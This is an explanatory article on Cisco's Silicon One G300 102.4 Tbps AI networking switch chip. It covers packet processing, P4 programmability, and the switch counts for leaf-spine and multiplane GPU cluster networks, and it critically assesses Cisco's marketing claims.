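# Cisco's Silicon One G300: the AI networking chip launched against Nvidia and Broadcom

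## What Cisco announced and why AI clusters need fast switches

The Silicon One G300 is a switch chip from Cisco, the American network equipment maker. A switch chip is the processor inside a network switch. It receives small units of data and sends each one out through the port that leads toward its destination. The G300 can move 102.4 terabits of data per second (Tbps). Cisco designed it for data centers where thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) work together to train or run AI models.

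Cisco presented the chip on 10 February 2026 at Cisco Live, its conference in Amsterdam. It also announced two lines of switches that use the chip, the N9000 and the Cisco 8000, in air-cooled and liquid-cooled versions, and new optical modules, the plug-in parts that turn electrical signals into light for the fiber between machines. In its press release, Cisco (2026) promised all of this for "this year", and in its launch blog it gave the second half of 2026 as its target for the first systems. Customers could already get the software kit for programming the chip.

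Cisco wants to sell to hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies), neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs), telecom operators, government-backed clouds and ordinary enterprises. Kevin Wolterweber, who runs Cisco's data center business, explained that for two or three years the company had mainly built training clusters with hyperscalers, but now saw demand from a wider group (SiliconANGLE, *Cisco targets high-speed AI networking with 102.4Tbps chip, liquid-cooled switches*, 2026).

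In *Cisco unveils new AI networking chip, taking on Broadcom and Nvidia*, Nellis (2026) described the launch for Reuters as a bid for part of a "$600 billion AI infrastructure spending boom". Nellis named no source for the number, but it is a sum of the hyperscalers' own spending forecasts for the year. Four days earlier, Reuters' *Global software, data firms slide as AI disruption fears compound jitters* (2026) had put their announced plans at over $600 billion. *Big Tech's quarter in four charts* (Varghese and Rooprai, 2026) put the total for Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta at more than $630 billion, including $200 billion from Amazon. Sharon Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the figure had grown to about $700 billion by late April.

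Much of that money goes to buildings, power supply and GPUs, so it is a poor guide to what a switch maker could earn. Alan Weckel of the research firm 650 Group expects yearly sales of data center switches for Ethernet, the standard that most such networks use, to pass $100 billion. That figure is a better guide to the market Cisco is after, though it comes from a supporting quote in Cisco's own press release.

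### The chip and the "router"

Nellis wrote that Cisco had launched "a new chip and router", but the G300 is a switching chip, not a routing chip. Cisco (2026) calls it a "standalone switching processor" in the data sheet. The word "router" probably comes from the Cisco 8000 name. Cisco (2019) introduced that line as routers for telecom carriers and large web companies, and Techzine's *Silicon One is the engine under the hood of Cisco's AI story* still called the machines routers in covering the Amsterdam launch. Cisco's current routing chip for AI data centers is the P200, which Cisco (2025) announced in October 2025 with a router called the 8223. Cisco also included new P200 machines in the February launch, which probably added to the confusion.

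Switches and routers do much the same job, and the most important difference between these two chips is memory. When a port is busy, packets wait in a buffer. The G300's buffer is on the chip. The P200 also has an on-chip buffer, but Cisco (2025) lists a large second buffer in its data sheet, beside the chip in the same package.

The 8223 needs the extra memory because it supports links of up to 1,000 km at 800 gigabits per second (Gbps). Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel that far in fiber. If congestion builds at the far end, a warning takes 5 milliseconds to reach the sender, and data already in transit keeps arriving for another 5. In those 10 milliseconds, a single full link delivers about a gigabyte, roughly four times what the G300's whole buffer can hold. Inside one building, the same delay is a few microseconds at most, so a small, fast buffer is enough.

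### How data crosses an AI cluster

Data travels through a network in packets of at most several thousand bytes, each with a header that carries the destination address. A GPU or server connects to the network through a network interface card (NIC), which splits outgoing data into packets. Switches along the way read each packet's header to choose the port to send it out through, and a NIC at the destination reassembles the data.

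No single switch has enough ports for a large cluster, so operators build networks in layers. In the usual two-layer design, leaf switches connect to the GPUs, and every leaf connects to every switch in a second layer, the spine. In a March white paper, Cisco (2026) simulated such a network with 8,192 GPUs, each with a 400 Gbps NIC, connected by 64 leaf and 32 spine switches, all G300s.

In this example, each leaf uses half of its chip's 102.4 Tbps to connect 128 GPUs at 400 Gbps each, and the other half for two 800 Gbps links to each of the 32 spines. A packet for a GPU on another leaf crosses three switches (leaf, spine, leaf) and can go through any of the 32 spines. Because the two halves are equal, a leaf can pass on everything its GPUs send if the traffic spreads evenly over the links to the spines, but in practice traffic is often uneven.

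Engineers also sort AI networks by reach. A scale-up network joins the GPUs within a rack or another tightly coupled group, a scale-out network joins the racks of one data center, and a scale-across network joins several data centers. Nvidia introduced the term "scale-across" in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco's 51.2T Silicon One P200 chip brings scale-across to distributed AI* (2025). The leaf-and-spine cluster above is a scale-out network, which is the G300's main use. Cisco built the P200 for scale-across networks, though it also advertises the G300 for scale-up networks and for some designs that span data centers.

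### One exchange among four GPUs

In an ordinary data center, many applications send small amounts of data at unrelated times, and Cisco (2024) explained in an earlier white paper that the total load stays fairly steady. If one web request runs late, only one user waits. By contrast, GPUs in a training run compute for a while, then all send data at once and wait until the exchange is complete. Engineers call this exchange a collective operation.

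One common collective operation is the all-reduce. Suppose four GPUs train the same model, each with its own copy and its own share of the examples. After each round, every GPU has a long list of proposed corrections to the model. The copies must stay identical, so each GPU needs the sum of all four lists. In a ring all-reduce, each GPU sends data only to the next one, and GPU 4 sends back to GPU 1. Each GPU cuts its list into four blocks, A to D, and the exchange takes six steps.

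| Step | GPU 1 sends | GPU 2 sends | GPU 3 sends | GPU 4 sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | D | A | B | C |
| 3 | C | D | A | B |
| 4 | B (complete) | C (complete) | D (complete) | A (complete) |
| 5 | A (complete) | B (complete) | C (complete) | D (complete) |
| 6 | D (complete) | A (complete) | B (complete) | C (complete) |

In the first three steps, each GPU adds its own numbers to the block it receives and passes the result on. After step 3, each block includes numbers from all four GPUs, so each GPU holds one complete sum. The last three steps pass those sums around the ring until every GPU has all four.

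If each list is 400 megabytes, each block is 100 megabytes. A 400 Gbps NIC sends a block in 2 milliseconds, so the six steps take 12 milliseconds. If a switch drops one packet of block D on its way from GPU 2 to GPU 3 in step 3, and resending the packet completes the block at 11 milliseconds instead of 6, GPU 3 cannot finish the sum for D until then. The finished block reaches GPU 4 at 13 milliseconds, GPU 1 at 15 and GPU 2 at 17. One dropped packet in one of the 24 transfers makes the exchange end 5 milliseconds late, and no GPU can get past the next exchange until GPU 2 has caught up.

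This gets worse as clusters grow. Cisco's 2024 paper gives the example of an all-to-all exchange, in which each of 256 GPUs sends different data to each of the other 255. The exchange involves 65,280 transfers and finishes only when the slowest one does. If one transfer in 100,000 runs late, at random, about 48% of these exchanges run late. Martin Lund, who heads the Cisco group that develops the chips, told Nellis that in networks with tens or hundreds of thousands of connections, this kind of problem "happens quite regularly".

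One bad link can leave all 8,192 GPUs in the example from Cisco's March white paper idle, which wastes money because the hardware is expensive. Cisco priced one Nvidia Blackwell GPU at $30,000 to $40,000, so all 8,192 would cost roughly $250 million to $330 million.

### Two measures of time

Collective completion time (CCT) is how long one collective operation takes, which was 17 milliseconds in the case of the dropped packet. Job completion time (JCT) is how long a whole job takes, such as a training run with many thousands of these operations.

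A faster network directly shortens the collective completion time (CCT), but its effect on the job completion time (JCT) depends on how long the GPUs wait for data. If a training step takes 1,000 milliseconds and the GPUs spend 400 of them waiting for exchanges, cutting the CCT by a quarter saves 100 milliseconds per step, and the job finishes 10% sooner. The saving shrinks, and can disappear, if the software has the GPUs compute while the data is moving.

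Cisco has not always distinguished between the two. In the 2024 paper, "job completion time" means the time from the start of one exchange until every GPU has its results, which the company's 2026 paper calls CCT. Cisco's headline promise for the G300 is a 28% cut in job completion time, a figure the company derived from simulations. If that figure refers to the time of an exchange, the improvement would be much smaller than a 28% cut in the time of a training run.

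### Silicon One, and why Cisco makes chips

The G300 belongs to Silicon One, a chip family that Cisco started in December 2019. Cisco had by then designed chips for its own machines for more than 25 years, as IT World Canada's *Cisco launches Silicon One, enters component biz* noted, but its routers and switches had used separate designs. Silicon One was meant to serve both. Its first chip, the Q100, handled 10.8 Tbps and grew out of Cisco's 2016 purchase of the chip company Leaba Semiconductor, according to the research firm Cignal AI. Cisco (2023) followed with the G200, a 51.2 Tbps switch chip for AI clusters and large web companies, so The Stack (2026) was wrong to call the G300 Cisco's first AI networking chip. The P200 brought the same speed to routing in 2025. The G300 doubled that speed and moved from 5-nanometer to 3-nanometer manufacturing. In October 2026 Cisco added the G302,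 which has half the G300's speed, and the first G300 systems were shipping by then, as Narcisi (2026) reported in *OCP 2026*.

Cisco's first Silicon One chips took more than $1 billion and five years to develop, executives told Vanian (2019) in *Cisco CEO Chuck Robbins Talks About His Big New Bet on Chips*. Cisco spent the money mainly because large buyers of network equipment, such as Facebook and Microsoft, had begun to design their own switches and hire overseas manufacturers to build them. These companies had little use for finished Cisco switches but still needed chips for their own. "The biggest cloud providers aren't going to buy their gear," the analyst Patrick Moorhead told Vanian. So Cisco began to sell the chip by itself, and Facebook, Microsoft and AT&T were among the first buyers. Chuck Robbins, Cisco's chief executive, said in 2019 that customers had asked for this and that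 the company had no grand plan to become a chip maker. By the time of the G200, The Next Platform's *Cisco Guns For InfiniBand With Silicon One G200* described Cisco as increasingly serious about selling chips as a separate business.

Designing its own chip also makes Cisco less dependent on Broadcom. Cisco was a large Broadcom customer in 2019, and Broadcom also sells switch chips to Cisco's competitors. A switch maker that buys its central part from the same supplier as its competitors can compete only on software, service and price. With its own chip, Cisco can decide how the hardware handles congested links and bursts of traffic, and it now promotes those features to sell the G300.

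Nvidia makes most of the GPUs and also makes network chips, so a customer can buy both from it. Cisco works with Nvidia on several products but competes with it on this one. Lund told reporters in Amsterdam, including The Stack, that AI computing will eventually split among specialized processors from different makers, so the network between them has to be open to all. Cisco's case for selling to AI data centers depends partly on this prediction, because such a split would create a need for independent switch suppliers. If large buyers instead keep buying GPUs and networking from Nvidia as a package, Cisco will have to win on the merits of the chip alone.

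## How the chip processes a packet and can be reprogrammed

The G300 has to find the right port for every packet without falling behind. Packets in AI clusters often carry about 4,000 bytes of data. At 102.4 Tbps, about 3 billion of these arrive every second, and the smallest packets Ethernet allows would arrive at about 152 billion per second. No general-purpose processor can run a program that many times per second. The G300 keeps up because it has separate circuits for each stage of processing, so many packets can be at different stages at once.

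### From one port to another

A packet traveling from one GPU to another enters the chip through a SerDes (serializer/deserializer), which converts between the many slow parallel wires inside the chip and the few very fast ones outside it. The G300 data sheet (Cisco, 2026) lists 512 SerDes lanes at 224 Gbps each, enough for 200 Gbps of data plus error-correcting codes. To reach that speed, each lane uses four voltage levels instead of two, so each pulse carries two bits. However, the levels are closer together, so noise can more easily turn one into another.

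Cisco designs these circuits itself and said at the G200's launch that it had started that work around 2016. The G200 and G300 both have 512 SerDes channels, although Techzine reported that the G300 has more. The G300's channels run twice as fast. The G200's channels could drive a 4-meter copper cable. Cisco calls the G300's channels "long-reach", but its data sheet gives no distance.

A 400 Gbps port uses two lanes. The port logic joins their bits, finds where each packet starts and ends, and checks it for transmission errors. The chip has 512 of these port circuits, so every lane can serve as a separate port.

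The packet's next stop is the receive processor. A workshop presentation by a Cisco engineer, Sridharan (2025), in *Cisco Silicon One*, shows how this part works. A parser picks out the headers, and the processor looks up their contents in several kinds of table:

- A hash table finds exact matches, such as the hardware address of one NIC.
- A longest-prefix table finds the most specific of several overlapping entries, for example when one entry covers a whole data center and another covers a single rack.
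- A ternary content-addressable memory (TCAM) compares the header with all its entries at once and can ignore parts of them. This suits security rules that apply to a whole group of addresses.

The lookups produce an output port, or several equally good ones, in which case the load-balancing circuits select one. If the port is busy, the packet waits in the shared buffer. The traffic manager keeps several queues for each port, selects which queue sends next, and can mark packets to warn of congestion.

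When the packet's turn comes, the transmit processor reads the headers again and edits them. It typically writes the hardware addresses for the next link and lowers a counter that keeps lost packets from circling forever. The port logic then adds a new checksum, and the SerDes lanes send the packet out.

An ordinary computer processor in the same switch runs the operating system and fills in the tables. It doesn't forward packets, because its PCIe connection to the G300 carries only about 64 Gbps, a 1,600th of the chip's capacity. The G300 also has a small programmable engine that can create and receive packets itself. Silicon One chips use this engine, for example, to send test messages at fixed intervals to check that a link still works.

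Cisco promises that the G300 will run at full speed "at small packet sizes" but states neither the size nor a packet rate. It has published more about some of its older chips. In a Cisco Live session, Cisco (2025) said the Q200, a 12.8 Tbps chip, can process at most 8.1 billion packets per second, so it can run at full speed only if packets average about 200 bytes or more.

### The limit on chip size

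The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the G300 with its 3-nanometer process, according to Techzine's interview with Martin Lund in *Cisco dominates AI network design, when will silicon photonics mature*. The term "3-nanometer" refers to a generation of manufacturing and no longer to the size of any part of the chip. Each new generation fits more circuits into the same area, but the G300 is physically larger than the G200, as Nick Kucharewski, who runs Silicon One, told Techzine in February.

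Lund said manufacturers cannot currently make a chip much larger than this one. The machines that print circuits onto silicon expose one rectangle at a time, and the largest rectangle measures 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters. Manufacturers can exceed this limit by joining several pieces of silicon in one package, but the connections between them take up space and use power. Cisco has not published the G300's area, but Lund's remark suggests it is close to the maximum.

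The parts of the chip share a limited area, so a more flexible packet processor leaves less room for buffer memory and tables.

### A new header field in P4

P4 is a programming language for the receive and transmit processors. The programmer lists the headers a packet may have, the order they may come in, the tables to search and the changes to make. A new program can change almost everything that happens to a header, but it cannot add lanes, speed them up or enlarge the buffer.

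Congestion signaling (CSIG) shows why this is useful. CSIG adds a small tag between a packet's Ethernet header and its IP header, and switches use the tag to report the most congested link on the packet's route. A much simplified version in P4 could look like this:

```
header congestion_t {
    bit<16> next_type;   // which header follows
    bit<8>  switch_id;   // where the fullest link is
    bit<8>  free;        // free capacity there, in percent
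}

action report_congestion() {
    if (my_free < hdr.congestion.free) {
        hdr.congestion.free = my_free;
        hdr.congestion.switch_id = my_id;
    }
}
```

The header block gives the position and length of each number in the tag. The action replaces the number in the packet with the free capacity of the switch's outgoing link, but only if that capacity is lower.

Suppose the sender sets "free" to 100. The first leaf's link to the spine is 60% free, so the leaf writes 60. The spine's next link is only 15% free, so the spine writes 15 and its identification number. The last leaf has 40% free, which is more than 15%, so it changes nothing. The receiver reports the 15 back to the sender, which can then slow down.

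A fixed chip designed before CSIG existed has no circuits for the tag. The tag puts an unknown code where the IP header would normally be, so the chip may forward the packet with the tag unchanged or drop it, and its owner has to wait for a new chip to use CSIG. The operator of a programmable chip can load a new program, but Cisco's compiler first has to fit it onto the chip's tables and engines, so a feature that needs too much table memory will not work. CSIG did fit, and Sridharan reported that Silicon One handled it at full throughput.

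### What Cisco has added to older chips

Cisco's main evidence for this approach is the G200. Two years after that chip's launch, the Ultra Ethernet Consortium, an industry group, published version 1.0 of its specification for Ethernet in AI clusters. Cisco wrote in its G300 launch post that it had since implemented the specification in the G200 without changing the silicon.

That is a good example of the benefit, but Cisco did not list which parts of the specification the G200 supports. Much of the specification covers the NICs and software at either end of the network rather than the switches between them. Some optional features, such as resending a damaged packet over a single link, belong to the port logic, which a P4 program does not normally control. "Implemented" could therefore mean anything from a few header functions to nearly every feature meant for switches.

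Sridharan gives a more specific list of features that Cisco added to finished Silicon One chips, including packet trimming, which is also part of Ultra Ethernet. With trimming, a switch that has no room for a packet cuts off the data and sends the header on, so the receiver knows at once what is missing and can ask for it again. In the all-reduce example above, one lost packet delayed a block by 5 milliseconds. Trimming can remove most of such a delay if the sender would otherwise have waited for a timer to run out.

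Another addition saves table space. Suppose an operator wants 1,000 machines to communicate with one another and with nobody else. A separate rule for each pair would take about a million entries. Cisco reprogrammed the chip to group the machines first, which reduced this to 1,000 address entries and two rules.

Sridharan also described three customers who wanted the chip to apply security rules at different points. One wanted the check before anything else, the second before the chip decides where to send a packet, and the third after it has picked one of several paths, so that the rule could include the output port. In a fixed-function chip, the circuit determines the order of these steps. Cisco has also used new programs to work around bugs it found after manufacturing.

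### What the flexibility costs

Sridharan compared four ways to build a packet processor:

| Design | Delay | Packets accepted | Programmable | Steps per packet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed circuits | Ultra-low | One per clock tick | No | Fixed number |
| Programmable pipeline | Low | One per clock tick | Yes | Fixed number |
| Run to completion | Low | One per clock tick | Yes | As many as needed |
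| Array of processors | High | One per several ticks | Yes | As many as needed |

The G300 combines a fast path for normal traffic with run-to-completion processing for complex cases. A run-to-completion engine keeps each packet until the program processing it ends, so simple packets leave sooner than complicated ones. A pipeline, by contrast, has a fixed number of steps. A packet that needs even one extra step must usually go through twice, which uses the capacity of two packets.

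Cisco once built fully flexible chips too. The Next Platform's *A Rare Peek Inside A 400G Cisco Network Chip* described one that used 672 small processors to handle 400 Gbps of traffic. At the same ratio, a 102.4 Tbps chip would need about 172,000 of them. Newer processors would be faster, but the comparison helps explain why switch chips use more specialized engines.

Even a specialized engine can do only limited work on each packet. Cisco says the G200 can perform more than 435 billion table lookups per second. Spread evenly across packets at full speed, that is about six lookups for each of the smallest packets, but about 285 for a packet with 4,000 bytes of data. AI training mostly sends large packets, which leaves a lot of room for new functions. Cisco has not published the G300's lookup rate, or how much the chip slows down when many packets need a long program.

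A programmable processor needs more memory than fixed circuits to hold its instructions, and more wiring so that any header field can reach any table. These additions take up area, use power and add some delay. Sridharan acknowledges the delay in a table but gives no numbers. Cisco had earlier promised "little to no power and performance tradeoff" for its G100 chip, also without a measurement. The G200 then used half the power for the same work and had half the delay of the G100, but it also moved from 7-nanometer to 5-nanometer manufacturing, so the improvement doesn't show how much power or delay programmability adds. Measuring that would require comparing a fixed and a programmable chip with the same speed, features and manufacturing process, and Cisco has published no such comparison. The G300 data sheet has no figures for power, delay or area either.

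Fixed chips also waste some area, because their designers include circuits for every protocol that any intended customer may need, and each customer uses only some of them.

The extra delay matters more for small transfers than for large ones. If programmability adds 100 nanoseconds per switch, a route through three switches takes 300 nanoseconds longer. A 100-megabyte block takes 2 milliseconds to send at 400 Gbps, so the delay lengthens the transfer by only 0.015%. But an 8-kilobyte message takes just 160 nanoseconds to send, which is less than the added delay. The case for a fixed design is therefore stronger in networks that carry many small, urgent messages, such as scale-up networks.

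Power is probably a smaller concern for the cluster as a whole. If flexibility added 100 watts per chip, the 96 switches in Cisco's example cluster would draw 9.6 kilowatts more, while 8,192 GPUs at about 1 kilowatt each draw more than 8 megawatts. The extra heat would be harder to handle inside the switch, because it has to leave a single small chip.

The better argument for fixed chips is that some operators will seldom use the flexibility. A hyperscaler that controls both ends of its network can put many new functions into its NICs and servers instead, and may replace its switches after a few years anyway to get more speed. Reprogramming then helps only if an important feature arrives before the switches are replaced, as Ultra Ethernet did for the G200. Cisco adds that operators often run old and new switches together, and that without reprogramming, the new ones can use only the features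 the old ones support. The G300's flexibility is therefore most valuable to operators that expand a cluster in stages and keep their older equipment.

### Running other software on the switch

A P4 program sets what the chip can do with a packet, but the operating system on the switch's ordinary processor decides what goes into the tables. Large operators often want to choose that system. Cisco's software development kit (SDK) gives them C and C++ functions to control the chip. Sridharan's slides show the SDK beneath three of Cisco's own operating systems, as well as FBOSS, which Meta developed for its data centers, and SONiC, an open-source system that Microsoft started.

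SONiC runs on chips from many makers because of its switch abstraction interface (SAI), a set of commands that *Cisco seriously amps up Silicon One chip, router for AI data center* describes as vendor-independent. When SONiC receives a new route from a neighboring switch, it issues an SAI command to add that route. On a G300, Cisco's software translates the command into entries in the chip's tables. Other makers' software does the same for their chips, so SONiC does not have to change.

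This works less well for new features. If an operator adds a function in P4, SAI may not yet have a command for it. Cisco's tools generate new SDK functions along with the new program, and the operator can use those or extend SAI. Either way, some of the operator's software then works only on Cisco chips, so an operator that wants to be able to change suppliers has a reason to avoid the features that make the G300 different.

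Customers could start on this software before they had a switch, because Cisco supplies a simulated chip that runs SONiC. The slides in Cisco's *AI Networking for Inference at Scale* (May 2026) listed NX-OS, Cisco's own data center operating system, for the coming G300 machines. In October, Cisco extended its SONiC support from the Cisco 8000 line to the Nexus 9000 (N9000) line. Narcisi reported that customers can either combine Cisco's SDK with the community's version of SONiC or their own, or use a version that Cisco has tested and supports.

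The extension also covers the Nexus 9100 models, which use Nvidia's Spectrum chips. Customers can run SONiC on Cisco switches with either company's silicon, which makes it easier to try the G300 or move away from it. For now, NX-OS still has one advantage in Cisco's Live Protect, which shields a switch from a newly disclosed security flaw until the operator can install the full fix. Cisco does not plan to offer Live Protect for SONiC until mid-2027.

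## How port count sets the number of switches

Cisco promises that a cluster of 128,000 GPUs will need only 750 switches with the G300 instead of 2,500, according to Brinkmann and Söldner in *New 102.4 Tbit/s Switching Chip Silicon One G300 for AI Data Centers*. The saving depends on the chip's radix, the number of ports it offers at a given speed, because switches with more ports can connect a large cluster in fewer layers. The G300 can divide its 102.4 Tbps into 512 ports of 200 Gbps.

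Both of Cisco's numbers exactly match the standard formulas for layered networks if each GPU has a 200 Gbps link. The calculation below assumes that speed and is a reconstruction, not Cisco's own.

### From ports to switches

In a two-layer network where every switch has k ports of the same speed, each leaf keeps full bandwidth by using half its ports for GPUs and half for spines, as in the 8,192-GPU example. If each leaf has one link to each spine, there are k/2 spines. Each spine has k ports, so it can connect to k leaves. The largest such network therefore has k leaves with k/2 GPUs each, or k²/2 GPUs in total.

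For the G300, k is 512 and the limit is 131,072 GPUs. A cluster of 128,000 GPUs needs 500 leaves with 256 GPUs each. Their 128,000 links to the second layer fill 250 spines, which makes 750 switches. (An operator would probably install 256 spines, so that every leaf has exactly one link to each.)

A 51.2 Tbps chip has only 256 ports at 200 Gbps, so a two-layer network can connect at most 32,768 GPUs. A third layer raises the limit to k³/4 for switches with k ports, or about 4.2 million GPUs here. For 128,000 GPUs, a three-layer network needs 2,500 switches: 1,000 leaves, 1,000 in the middle and 500 at the top.

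Counting the switch ports each GPU uses is a quicker way to get the same totals. In a two-layer network, each GPU uses three ports, one for its own link and two for the ends of a link between leaf and spine. A third layer adds another link, so each GPU uses five. Dividing by k, the number of ports per switch, gives 3N/k switches for N GPUs in a two-layer network and 5N/k in a three-layer one.

Cisco's 3.3-fold reduction in the number of switches has two sources. The G300 has twice as many ports as the older chip, which halves the number. Removing a layer reduces it by another factor of 5/3, or about 1.7.

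Published designs agree with the formulas. A Cisco reference design for clusters of up to about 8,000 GPUs uses 128 leaves and 64 spines, the numbers the two-layer formula gives for switches with 128 ports of 400 Gbps. Arista, a competing switch maker, calculated in a white paper that about 131,000 GPUs with 400 Gbps links would need 5,120 such switches in three layers. The switches would fill 214 racks, use about 328,000 optical modules and draw almost 9 megawatts.

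Broadcom had made nearly the same comparison as Cisco when it launched its 102.4 Tbps chip, the Tomahawk 6, in June 2025. The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs* reported 3.3 times fewer switches and 1.7 times fewer optical modules for 131,072 endpoints at 200 Gbps. Broadcom expected the flatter network to use about half the power, since optics account for roughly 70% of a network's power use. Any chip with 512 ports of 200 Gbps offers the same saving.

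### What faster links do to the limit

Doubling the speed of each port halves the number of ports, which cuts the two-layer limit to a quarter.

| Speed of each port | Ports on a G300 | GPUs in two layers of G300s | GPUs in two layers of 51.2 Tbps switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Gbps | 512 | 131,072 | 32,768 |
| 400 Gbps | 256 | 32,768 | 8,192 |
| 800 Gbps | 128 | 8,192 | 2,048 |
| 1,600 Gbps | 64 | 2,048 | – |

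Arista's *AI Network Solution Guide* gives the same limits for the company's own 102.4 Tbps switch, and the last column matches slides Arista (2026) presented in February.

The assumption of 200 Gbps per GPU is low. OpenAI's large clusters of Nvidia GB200 GPUs use 800 Gbps NICs, and Nvidia plans 1,600 Gbps for each GPU in its newer Rubin generation. When Broadcom made the same assumption earlier, Gazettabyte's *Data Centre Switching* warned that 200 Gbps might be too little. If each of the 128,000 GPUs has a single 400 Gbps link, a G300 network also needs three layers and 2,500 switches, the same number Cisco gives for the older equipment. At 800 Gbps per GPU, the network needs 5,000 switches.

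The speed of the links between switches also limits the size of a cluster. In its March white paper, Cisco simulated a second, larger cluster of 16,384 GPUs, with 128 leaves and 64 spines. The GPUs have 400 Gbps links, but the leaves connect to the spines at 800 Gbps. At that speed, each spine has only 128 ports, all in use, so the cluster cannot grow without rewiring. With 400 Gbps links to the spines, the same design could reach 32,768 GPUs, but each leaf would need twice as many of them.

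### Splitting each GPU's link over parallel networks

Operators can have both fast GPU connections and many ports per switch if they build several networks side by side. In this multiplane design, an 800 Gbps NIC might have four 200 Gbps ports, each connected to a separate two-layer network, or plane, with its own leaves and spines. Every GPU connects to every plane. For 128,000 GPUs, each plane needs 750 G300s, so four planes need 3,000.

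That is four times Cisco's headline number, but 40% fewer than the 5,000 G300s that a single three-layer network with the same bandwidth would need. The ratio is again 5 to 3, because the multiplane design removes a layer without changing the chip. NVIDIA advertises the same saving, saying that multiplane designs need 1.7 times fewer switches.

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes networks of this kind at OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the paper, they need three fifths as many switches and two thirds as many optical modules as a three-layer network. The number of modules falls less because the links between GPUs and leaf switches remain. Each GPU's traffic needs capacity on two links instead of three, with a module at both ends of each link.

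A flatter network also has lower latency, because the longest route crosses three switches instead of five. On one of their clusters, Araujo and colleagues measured 5.09 microseconds for a tiny message between two NICs on the same leaf and 6.54 microseconds when it crossed a spine. The two extra switches and their cables added about 1.5 microseconds, and a third layer would probably add a similar amount. Small messages benefit most from a flatter network, and larger leaves let more of them stay within one leaf. A G300 leaf serves 256 GPUs with 200 Gbps ports, or 64 with 800 Gbps ports.

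The planes have no links between them, so a packet that enters a congested plane has to stay there, and the NIC must spread traffic well from the start. Suppose one of four planes loses half its capacity. The network could still carry 87.5% of its normal traffic, but a NIC that keeps sending an equal share to each plane is limited by the slowest one and gets only 50%. Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* and argue that only NIC hardware that tracks congestion separately on each plane can react quickly enough. Nvidia sells such hardware, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but Arista broadly agrees. According to Arista's guide, AI software can handle two planes without special NICs, but efficiency falls with more planes unless the NIC helps.

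### Whether 2,500 switches is a fair baseline

In its comparison, Cisco gives the older chip 256 ports. But Cisco's own 51.2 Tbps chip, the G200, can also run with 512 ports of 100 Gbps, according to its data sheet. An operator could build two planes this way and give each GPU one 100 Gbps link to each plane. Each plane would again need 750 switches, for a total of 1,500.

Compared with this baseline, the G300 needs 50% fewer switches instead of 70% fewer. The two networks have the same total switching capacity, so the G300 saves money and power only if one G300 switch costs less and draws less power than two older ones, which Cisco's claim about the number of switches doesn't establish.

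Cisco advertised this use of the older chip when it launched the G200 in 2023, promising that its 512 ports would connect about 32,000 GPUs at 400 Gbps in two layers, with 40% fewer switches. The 40% figure is correct if each leaf connects to 64 GPUs and has 256 links of 100 Gbps to the spines. That network needs 512 leaves and 256 spines, or 768 switches, instead of 1,280 in three layers. At 200 Gbps per GPU, the same design reaches 65,536 GPUs, so the 128,000-GPU cluster in Cisco's new example would still need the second plane.

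In Cisco's defense, the 512-port design was unusual for a long time. The Next Platform wrote in 2025 that it was not sure anyone had built a network that way with Broadcom's 51.2 Tbps chip. But Araujo and colleagues list one cluster with eight 100 Gbps planes on Nvidia's Spectrum-5 switches and another with four on Broadcom's Tomahawk 5.

The comparison changes again as GPUs get faster. These are the totals for 128,000 GPUs, calculated with the same formulas:

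| Bandwidth per GPU | G300s, single network | G300s, planes of 200 Gbps | 51.2 Tbps switches, planes of 100 Gbps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 Gbps | 750 (two layers) | 750 (one plane) | 1,500 (two planes) |
| 400 Gbps | 2,500 (three layers) | 1,500 (two planes) | 3,000 (four planes) |
| 800 Gbps | 5,000 (three layers) | 3,000 (four planes) | 6,000 (eight planes) |
| 1,600 Gbps | 14,000 (four layers) | 6,000 (eight planes) | 12,000 (sixteen planes) |

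The network in the bottom right entry may be hard to build. According to Arista's guide, the new protocols for multiplane networks work efficiently with up to eight planes per NIC. With eight planes, a 1,600 Gbps connection needs 200 Gbps ports, and the older chips then need three layers in each plane, or 20,000 switches in all. The G300's advantage would again be 3.3-fold, as Cisco claims, though a GPU with two NICs could avoid the eight-plane limit. Cisco's claim therefore overstates the G300's advantage for most clusters running today, but may be about right for the Rubin generation.

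### Cisco's objections and OpenAI's clusters

Cisco is critical of multiplane networks in its March white paper. It concedes that they improve scale and reliability, but objects that:

- each plane needs its own switches and connections, which multiplies the hardware;
- several planes are harder to operate than one network;
- the design requires expensive, advanced switches;
- redundancy duplicates equipment;
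- growth adds still more devices and links.

The first objection is right only if each plane has the full bandwidth of the network it replaces. If the planes share that bandwidth, as in all the examples above, they need less hardware in total. The objection about redundancy is similarly weak, because the planes carry traffic all the time rather than sitting idle as spares. Cisco's white paper doesn't calculate the cost for either point. The 750-switch claim also depends on multiple planes once a GPU needs more than 200 Gbps.

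Operations are a more serious concern. An eight-plane network has eight links per NIC to connect, monitor and repair, and a wrongly connected cable can be hard to find among hundreds of thousands. To reduce the cabling, Nvidia's design uses passive boxes that sort the fibers.

OpenAI's experience is the best evidence on this so far. *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that the company's largest GB200 clusters, including those at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater sites, use Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC). OpenAI developed this protocol with Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Intel to spread each transfer over hundreds of paths on all planes. Oracle also describes its own multiplane design, which splits each 800 Gbps NIC into four links.

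During one training job on about 75,000 GPUs, operators had to reboot four spine switches and did not need to coordinate with the people running the job. They also leave faulty links between leaves and spines in service during repairs, because the NICs stop using them until they work again. Araujo and colleagues say that one aim was to let small teams run networks with thousands of switches, and these examples suggest that extra planes need not mean extra work. However, the operators had to adopt new NICs, a new protocol and a different way of routing to achieve this.

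A link failure also does less damage when a GPU has several links. If one of eight fails, the GPU loses an eighth of its bandwidth, whereas before MRC the whole job would have failed. But a NIC's links can all share one optical module, and if that module fails, the GPU loses every plane at once and the connection breaks. Araujo and colleagues call such failures rare.

The companies that built these clusters also wrote the reports about them. They had no large conventional network to compare with, so they calculated their savings in switches and optics, as Cisco did, rather than measuring them. Still, a job of this size shows that multiplane networks work in practice.

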